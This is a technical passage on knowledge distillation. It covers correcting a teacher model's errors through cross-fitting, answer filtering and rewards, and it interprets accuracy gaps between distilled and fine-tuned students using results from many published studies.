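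Cross-fitting alone doesn't correct a biased teacher. It gives the student a more accurate picture of what the teacher would predict on new inputs, including the teacher's systematic mistakes. In Dao and colleagues' theory, cross-fitting deals with a teacher that has overfitted, and loss correction deals with one that is too simple or hasn't trained enough. In one problem they construct, the squared error of direct imitation falls no faster than 1/√n, while with both methods it falls like 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the error falls about tenfold at most with direct imitation and about a hundredfold with both methods.

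The experiments broadly match the theory. On a credit dataset with a large random forest as teacher, cross-fitting improved the student by up to 4 points of AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the census income data, Dao and colleagues made the teacher too simple by limiting the depth of its trees. Loss correction consistently helped, and with the shallowest teachers the student did better than its teacher. On CIFAR-10, the two methods raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points, mostly through cross-fitting. The researchers had made those teachers overfit on purpose by turning off random cropping and flipping of images, so the gains would probably be smaller with ordinary training.

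Both methods need a true label for every input the student trains on, and cross-fitting also requires several teachers. Training several large teachers takes a lot of compute, but it is possible. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, use a 72-billion-parameter teacher to classify pupils' mistakes in mathematics. They fine-tune a separate version for each part of the data, so that each pupil's explanation gets soft labels from a version that hasn't trained on it. They also give the true labels more influence on examples near the boundary between categories.

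### Checking the final answer

When a language model solves a problem in many steps, nobody has a true label for each word, but the correct final answer is often known. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, found that the teacher alone can be a poor guide to which solutions are right. They had students write 16 solutions to each question and compared the distillation loss on solutions with right and wrong final answers. This loss is the logarithm of the student's probability for the whole text minus the logarithm of the teacher's, so a lower loss means that the teacher gives the text a higher probability relative to the student. The table shows how often the wrong solution had the lower loss.

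| Student and teacher | Two sets of maths problems | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 and 27 billion parameters | 22% and 26% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 billion | 36% and 39% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 32 billion | 35% and 38% | 50% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test academic knowledge. On SuperGPQA, the loss with Qwen3 teachers favoured the right solution less than half the time, and the largest teacher did worst. On maths, the loss favoured the right solution about 60–80% of the time. The loss also depends on the student's probabilities and adds up over the length of the text, so the comparison doesn't reflect likelihood alone. But this kind of distillation minimises that loss, so a student trained on it would often move towards the wrong solution.

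The simplest remedy is to train the student only on those teacher-written solutions whose final answers are correct. This resembles the reliability weights above, except that the developer knows which answers are wrong and can give them a weight of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, STaR, in which a model trains on its own solutions, filtered in the same way.

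A reward can do the same job while the student writes its own solutions. Suppose a right answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0, and training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from student to teacher. The best possible student then gives each solution a probability proportional to

teacher's probability × exp(r/β)

If correct solutions make up 30% of the teacher's probability and β = 0.5, the reward multiplies their odds by e² ≈ 7.4, and the student is correct 76% of the time. As β approaches zero, their probability approaches 100%, which is the goal of filtering.

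*OPOD* (2026), a method for models that handle text, images and sound, combines the reward with the teacher's probabilities. It counts the teacher's log-probability for the student's final answer only if the answer is correct, so the student gets no credit for a wrong answer to which the teacher assigns a high probability. Because a log-probability is never positive, this term needs a separate bonus for correctness to score right answers above wrong ones. Another term gives credit for reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable under the teacher, even if the student then answers wrongly, so difficult questions can still contribute to training.

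The best measurement of what checking adds comes from image generation. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) compared students trained on a teacher's unfiltered pictures with students trained only on pictures that an automatic checker had confirmed as matching the prompt. With identical prompts, checking raised the student's score by 5.7 points, which put it above the teacher's score for a single attempt. The gain was larger where the teacher was weaker. It was 8.0 points for drawing the right number of objects, where the teacher scored 80.5, and 3.4 points for placing them correctly, where the teacher scored 90.3. In a separate test, one picture from the best student scored 91.4, about the same as the better of two pictures from the teacher (91.1). Reasoning in text may behave differently, but the gain should have the same source, because filtering removes the teacher's errors before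 the student can copy them.

Filtering also changes which questions remain. If the teacher solves a question 90% of the time, eight attempts will almost certainly include a correct solution. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the chance falls to 57%, and a question it never solves disappears from the training set. The student therefore gets the least help with the teacher's weakest subjects. Filtering can also discard good solutions, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a program comparing answers may reject a correct one in an unexpected format.

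### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

Checking only the answer doesn't correct faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. The reward formula multiplies the probability of every solution with the right answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as the teacher had them. If a third of the teacher's right answers come from faulty reasoning, a third of the student's will too.

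According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a right answer can hide guesses, skipped steps, errors of logic or arithmetic, and misused definitions or theorems. Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable to this problem. A teacher that knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get 55% right, and 27% of the solutions that pass the filter will be lucky guesses. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on training a medical language model, describes this as a serious limitation because a model can reach the correct letter through illogical or medically false reasoning.

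True labels can help when they are used to filter the teacher's solutions, but showing the teacher the correct answer before it writes makes the student worse. Nearly every solution then passes the filter, but the teacher may justify the answer instead of deriving it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two pipelines that differ only in whether the teacher sees the answer, and finds that showing it lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the known answer early. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

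Some methods also try to check the reasoning. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives each candidate solution to a frozen copy of the student and keeps those from which the copy can recover the correct answer. This tests whether the reasoning is useful to the student, though useful reasoning can still contain a false step. If no candidate passes, the method uses the teacher's draft when its answer is correct, and otherwise trains the student on the correct answer alone.

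A language model can also grade the steps directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model checks each solution three times. If each check has a 20% chance of approving a faulty solution and the checks are independent, requiring all three to approve cuts that chance to 0.8%. It also raises a 10% chance of rejecting a sound solution to 27%. But three checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the model consistently accepts a misused theorem, the solution will pass all three checks, and the student will learn the mistake even though every final answer in the dataset is correct.

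## What does the accuracy gap between distilled and fine-tuned models show?

Before doing the work of correcting a teacher's outputs, a developer needs to know whether the teacher's errors are what limits the student. One way to find out is to compare the distilled student with a model fine-tuned on the same inputs with true labels. The accuracy gap is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the distilled model's, on a test set with true labels. A positive gap means that training on true labels produced the more accurate model.

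The two students should differ only in their training targets. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs with the same design, starting weights and training settings. They subtract the fine-tuned student's accuracy from the distilled student's, the reverse of the order used here, so a positive number favours distillation. Some papers also use "distillation gap" for the difference between teacher and student, which doesn't involve a fine-tuned model.

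### What moves the gap

The teacher's accuracy splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (fine-tuned − teacher) + (teacher − distilled)

Suppose a student is 91% accurate when fine-tuned on true labels and 86% accurate when distilled from a teacher that is 88% accurate. The 5-point gap consists of the fine-tuned model's 3-point lead over the teacher and the distilled model's 2-point shortfall. Systematic teacher errors increase the lead. The shortfall grows when the student imitates its teacher poorly, for instance because it has too few inputs or its training fails.

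Other effects favour the distilled model. A teacher's targets can be cleaner than the dataset's labels, and the teacher can also label inputs that have no true label. Adding those inputs means the two models no longer differ only in their targets, but this is often the choice a developer faces, so it makes sense to measure the gap both with and without them.

These effects can cancel. If cleaner targets raise a student's accuracy by three points and systematic errors lower it by three, the gap is zero even though the student has learned the teacher's errors.

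*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines both systematic errors and poor imitation in entity recognition, the task of marking names and similar terms in a text. A student trained on a large language model's labels made about 80% of its omissions where the language model had also made an error. The share was similar for names it marked only in part, 63% for names it invented, and 55% for names it assigned to the wrong type. The remaining errors were the student's own. Because the comparison has no control student trained on human labels, these shares overstate how much the student inherited.

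### How agreement limits the difference

The second part of the gap has a strict limit, because student and teacher can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they choose different classes. Let a be their agreement, s the share of all inputs on which only the student is right, and t the share on which only the teacher is right. Then

student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = s − t

Both kinds of input are disagreements, so s + t can't exceed 1 − a. Neither share can be negative, so the gap between the two accuracies, s − t, can't exceed 1 − a in either direction.

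If the teacher is 88% accurate and the student agrees with it on 95% of examples, the student's accuracy lies between 83% and 93%. It is 83% if the teacher is right in every disagreement and 93% if the student is. A fine-tuned model with 96% accuracy would then beat the student by 3 to 13 points. A student that agrees closely with a mediocre teacher will always trail a fine-tuned model if training on the true labels yields accuracy well above the teacher's.

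In practice, disagreements between student and teacher mostly cancel out in overall accuracy. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled a ResNet-50 teacher with 95.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 into a smaller ResNet-18. The two models agreed on 95.33% of test images, so the student's accuracy could have been anywhere from about 90.7% to 100%, and it was 94.91%. A ResNet-18 trained on true labels alone scored almost the same, 94.86%, though the distilled student's loss also gave half of its weight to true labels. Across four pairs of networks, ordinary distillation changed accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.08 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs.

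An earlier version of that study reported larger gains, which Yaşar attributes to choosing the training settings on the test images. The gains shrank once a separate validation set was used instead. Adapting the networks' first layers to small images raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.2 points, far more than any effect of distillation. A careless baseline can easily produce a gap of a few points that has nothing to do with the targets.

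### GPT-4 labels against human labels

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tested the gap directly on 14 social science classification tasks from five published studies. They chose datasets in password-protected archives so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the labels in training. For each task, GPT-4 and human annotators labelled the same 1,000 training texts, with GPT-4 giving only hard labels. The researchers then trained small language models on either the GPT-4 labels or the human labels and tested them on 1,000 other texts with human labels.

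Most of the classes were rare, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Precision is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's texts that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the medians over the 14 tasks for GPT-4 and for BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

| Model | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
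|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | – | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 1,000 from people | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 250 from people | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The student trained on GPT-4's labels has a median F1 only 0.04 below that of the model trained on the same number of human labels, and far above that of the model trained on 250 human labels. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that 1,000 labels cost about $15 from GPT-4 and $187 from trained research assistants.

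GPT-4's student and the model trained on human labels have similar F1 scores but tend to make opposite errors. GPT-4 assigned texts to the class too often, which gave it high recall and low precision, and its student did the same. The model trained on human labels assigned fewer texts to the class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts belong to a class. At these medians, GPT-4's student would flag 148 texts, 74 of them correctly, while the other model would flag 76, 54 of them correctly. A researcher estimating how common the class is would get 15% from the student and 8% from the other model, when the true share is 10%.

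The gap also varies between tasks, which the median does not show. For BERT, the two F1 scores were within 0.04 of each other in eight of the 14 tasks. The model trained on human labels scored at least 0.08 higher in five tasks, and the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.08 higher in one, finding references to race or ethnicity.

The largest difference was in finding references to political groups in headlines and social media posts, where F1 was 0.62 for the model trained on human labels and 0.34 for the one trained on GPT-4's labels. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that a little under 60 of the 1,000 test texts contained such a reference. GPT-4 flagged too many texts, roughly 150, and its student inherited and increased this error, flagging more than 200. The model trained on human labels flagged fewer than 50.

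One poor result for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, evidently came from a failed training run rather than from GPT-4's labels. On recognising sentences about the past in party manifestos, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.85 when trained on human labels but zero when trained on GPT-4's, because it found none of these sentences. GPT-4 itself scored 0.74 on this task, and BERT scored 0.79 when trained on GPT-4's labels, so the labels were good enough to learn from.

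Pangakis and Wolken also tried to clean the labels by having GPT-4 label every text three times and dropping the roughly 15–20% of training texts on which its answers varied. Those answers were much less accurate than the consistent ones, but dropping them barely changed the students' F1. We would expect this if the inconsistent errors had mostly averaged out in training and the harm came from errors GPT-4 made every time. The smaller training set could also have offset a real benefit from cleaning.

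### The same test with newer teachers

Newer teachers can close the gap completely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Their teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B. People labelled 3,800 of the training comments, and the teachers labelled these and about 21,000 more. The table averages the published scores over four small student models. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

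| Source of labels | Training comments | Macro F1 | F1 for hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | 0.732 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | 0.739 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | 0.710 | 0.585 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 24,700 | 0.750 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3.5 | about 24,700 | 0.735 | 0.613 |

In the first three rows, the gap as defined above is slightly negative for GPT-5.2 and about 0.02 for Qwen3.5. With the extra comments, the students trained on Qwen3.5's labels caught up with those trained on human labels, and those trained on GPT-5.2's labels moved further ahead for three of the four student models. Labelling the whole collection with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316.

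A teacher can match human labels here partly because the human labels are noisy. Only one person labelled each training comment, and on the most contested topics, two annotators agreed on only 56–69% of comments. The test labels are more reliable, since each is the majority view of at least three people. If several people had labelled every training comment too, the model fine-tuned on those labels might well have been more accurate than the distilled one.

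The wording of the teacher's instructions also affected the results. Annotators answered whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile when it answered the same two questions, and 30.2% when it answered a single overall question. With 3,800 comments, students trained on the two-question labels had a macro F1 0.018 to 0.050 higher than those trained on the single-question labels. Part of any accuracy gap may therefore come from the prompt rather than the teacher model.

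### Test sets that hide the gap

All of these comparisons require true labels in the test set. If the teacher labels the test set, a model's measured accuracy is just its agreement with the teacher. The student that agrees with the 88%-accurate teacher on 95% of inputs would score 95% on such a test. A perfect model would score only 88%, because it disagrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. The student would therefore appear to be 7 points more accurate than the perfect model, when it is actually 7 to 17 points less accurate.

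Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) warn against this mistake and avoid it in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They distilled Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that flags harmful prompts, into models small enough to run quickly without a graphics processor. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts as either "safe" or one of seven categories of harm, and the researchers replaced a small share of its labels that were plainly wrong. The labels for the 6,361 test prompts came from independent sources.

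The "distillation gap" compares the students with their teacher, Llama Guard. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, the teacher's macro F1 was 0.556 and the neural students scored 0.503 or less. On prompts with adversarial wording, the student DistilBERT scored 0.618 and the teacher 0.588, with overlapping margins of error. These results show that much smaller models can come close to the teacher. They don't show how much the teacher's errors lowered the students' scores, because no student learned from true labels.

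That missing comparison matters for one of the study's conclusions. All the models did badly on "harmful advice", with an F1 of only about 0.20 over the whole test set for both the teacher and a network with 4 million parameters. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, since models of such different sizes and designs all fail on it. But every student learned the category from the same teacher, so inherited errors would produce the same pattern. Training one student on human labels for harmful advice would help distinguish the two explanations. If that student also failed, the definition would be the more likely cause.

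In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) used the teacher's labels for testing. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, sorted invented financial headlines into 35 kinds of event, and its answers from a single session served as the correct ones, so it scores 100% by construction. When the researchers trained a full-sized copy of the teacher on the teacher's own outputs, the copy's macro F1 was 0.847. They note that the drop isn't necessarily a loss of quality, because any change in the copy's answers counts as an error. Even the teacher, when it reasoned before answering, matched its own labels from another session only about 88% of the time. This test measures how well a compressed model preserves its teacher's behaviour, which was the purpose of the study, but it marks a student wrong for correcting the teacher's mistakes.

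### Where distillation wins

Distillation's advantage is clearest when the student has much less data than its teacher had. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 teacher on all of CIFAR-100, then trained pairs of ResNet-18 students on random subsets of it. The distilled students used no true labels.

| Share of the training images | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% | −9.8 |
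| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% | −25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% | −16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% | −8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% | −2.1 |

The distilled student needed only 40% of the images to match a model trained on all the true labels. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of books, though the gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, up to 6 points.

The advantage evidently comes from the teacher's estimate of which wrong classes are plausible, not from softer targets as such. Training students on true labels with a little probability spread evenly over the other classes never added more than 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its hard labels removed much of the benefit. The gains also tended to be larger when distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher more.

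A large negative gap doesn't mean that true labels are worse than a teacher's outputs. The teacher learned from every true label in the training set, so a student with 10% of the images benefited indirectly from the labels for the other 90%. The student's 60.8% accuracy in the table is well above the 35.4% it could reach with only the true labels for its own images, but well below the 74.4% the network reaches with all the true labels.

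A 2021 result on ImageNet had a similar cause. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on the outputs of a much larger network with 83.0% accuracy. The student reached 80.3% after 300 passes through the data and 82.3% after 9,600. Using two teachers raised it to 82.8%, then a record for a ResNet-50. When they kept the long training and blended images but replaced the teacher with the dataset's labels, the model did much worse and began to overfit.

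That experiment shares its settings between the two students, but the settings suit distillation better, since the dataset's labels may not fit the blended images. The teacher had also trained on a larger labelled collection than ImageNet. And distillation needed patience. On four smaller datasets, a student distilled for only 100 passes was much less accurate than a ResNet-50 that had started from pretrained weights and trained on true labels. (The different starting weights probably account for a good part of that difference.)

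### When true labels catch up

In principle, a fine-tuned model's error keeps shrinking as it gets more data, while a distilled model inherits a fixed error from its teacher. For the 400 unclear photographs of dogs and foxes, the expected squared error is 0.1875/n for a student trained on n true labels and b² for one that copies a teacher with an error of b. Training on true labels therefore gives a lower expected error when n is greater than 0.1875/b². That takes more than 75 labelled photographs if the teacher's error is 0.05, but only two if it is 0.35.

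Lanzillotta and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar pattern in neural networks. When teacher and student had the same design, the fine-tuned model caught up with the distilled one once it had about as much data as the teacher. Larger students needed less data to catch up. On text from books, a student four times the size of its teacher did equally well whether distilled or fine-tuned on about 8% of the teacher's data. A distilled student with more data than its teacher was only slightly more accurate than the teacher.

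Another experiment used teachers that had learned general image features from a large dataset and adapted only their last layer to a new task. With 1,020 labelled photographs of flowers, the distilled student was 41.4% accurate and the fine-tuned model 35.8%. With 75,750 photographs of food, the student was 75.1% accurate and the fine-tuned model 81.8%. The teacher was only 70.8% accurate on food, so the student improved on its teacher but was still nearly seven points below the model fine-tuned on the labels.

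For language models, Busbridge and colleagues measured when this happens across students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. For a model trained on true labels, they describe the cross-entropy on new text as

L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. As D grows, B/Dᵇ vanishes and only the student's size still limits it. The study concludes that distillation can't beat this limit. It gets a student to a given loss with less data or compute, but only up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond it, true labels do at least as well.

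Busbridge and colleagues recommend training a student on true labels if the developer would otherwise have to train a teacher just for that student. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will also serve other purposes. These comparisons are between pure distillation and training on true labels alone, but in pretraining a mix of the two often works best.

As teachers improved, students improved at first but eventually got worse, and the KL divergence between teacher and student grew throughout. The student's loss depended on the teacher only through the teacher's cross-entropy, regardless of how size and training had combined to produce it. In terms of the two parts of the gap, a stronger teacher has fewer errors to pass on, but a small student imitates it less well, and at some point the second effect outweighs the first.

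Repetition probably explains why the language-model result differs from the ImageNet one, where the network trained on true labels fell further behind as training went on. That network saw the same 1.28 million images thousands of times and began to memorise them, while most of the language models read each text only once. Longer training gives a fine-tuned model more information only if it includes new labels.

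### Which limit the gap reveals

The gap is easier to interpret alongside the teacher's accuracy. Each row of this table uses results from above to show a different limit. The figures are accuracies, except for the manifestos, which use F1 scores.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Teacher | Distilled | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 81.8% | 70.8% | 75.1% | The teacher's errors |
| Past tense in manifestos, RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 | Failed imitation |
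| Flower photographs | 35.8% | 86.6% | 41.4% | Too little data for the student |

In the first case, a developer should look for a better teacher or add true labels. In the second, the labels are fine, and the developer should work on improving the training. In the third, both students are far less accurate than the teacher, so changing the targets can help only a little. With plenty of data, the same pattern would suggest that the student is too small.

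A gap near zero is the hardest result to interpret, because small gains on common classes can offset a large loss on a rare one. Suppose a class makes up 2% of the inputs, and the fine-tuned model is 60% accurate on it while the distilled model is 10% accurate. That 50-point difference adds only one point to the average gap. If the distilled model is one point more accurate on everything else, the average gap is 0.02 points. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because two models that agree on 95% of all inputs can disagree on every example of a class that makes up the other 5%. Such a loss is more likely when the teacher assigns too little probability to a rare class, since training pulls the distilled model's average probability for each class towards the teacher's.

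Overall accuracy can even be higher for the worse model. In one of Pangakis and Wolken's tasks on fear and hate speech, the BERT model trained on human labels had a rounded accuracy of 100% but an F1 of zero, because the class was extremely rare and the model never found an example of it. GPT-4's student was 6 points less accurate, at 94%, and found a quarter of the examples, but also raised many false alarms.

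Accuracy losses can also be concentrated in one topic instead of one class. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues found that this hardly affected the overall scores, and that students trained on the teachers' labels were more confident in their mistakes. Students trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.9 in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2's students and 21–39% for Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases will therefore miss more of the errors of a student trained on a teacher's labels, even if its F1 is just as good.

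Measuring the gap for each class takes many more true labels than measuring the average gap. If exactly one of the two students is right on a share d of n test inputs, the standard error of the gap is at most √(d/n). With d = 10% and 1,000 test inputs, this limit is one percentage point. For a class with only 20 of those inputs and the same d, it is about seven points. A developer would need 1,000 examples of that class to measure its gap as precisely as the average.
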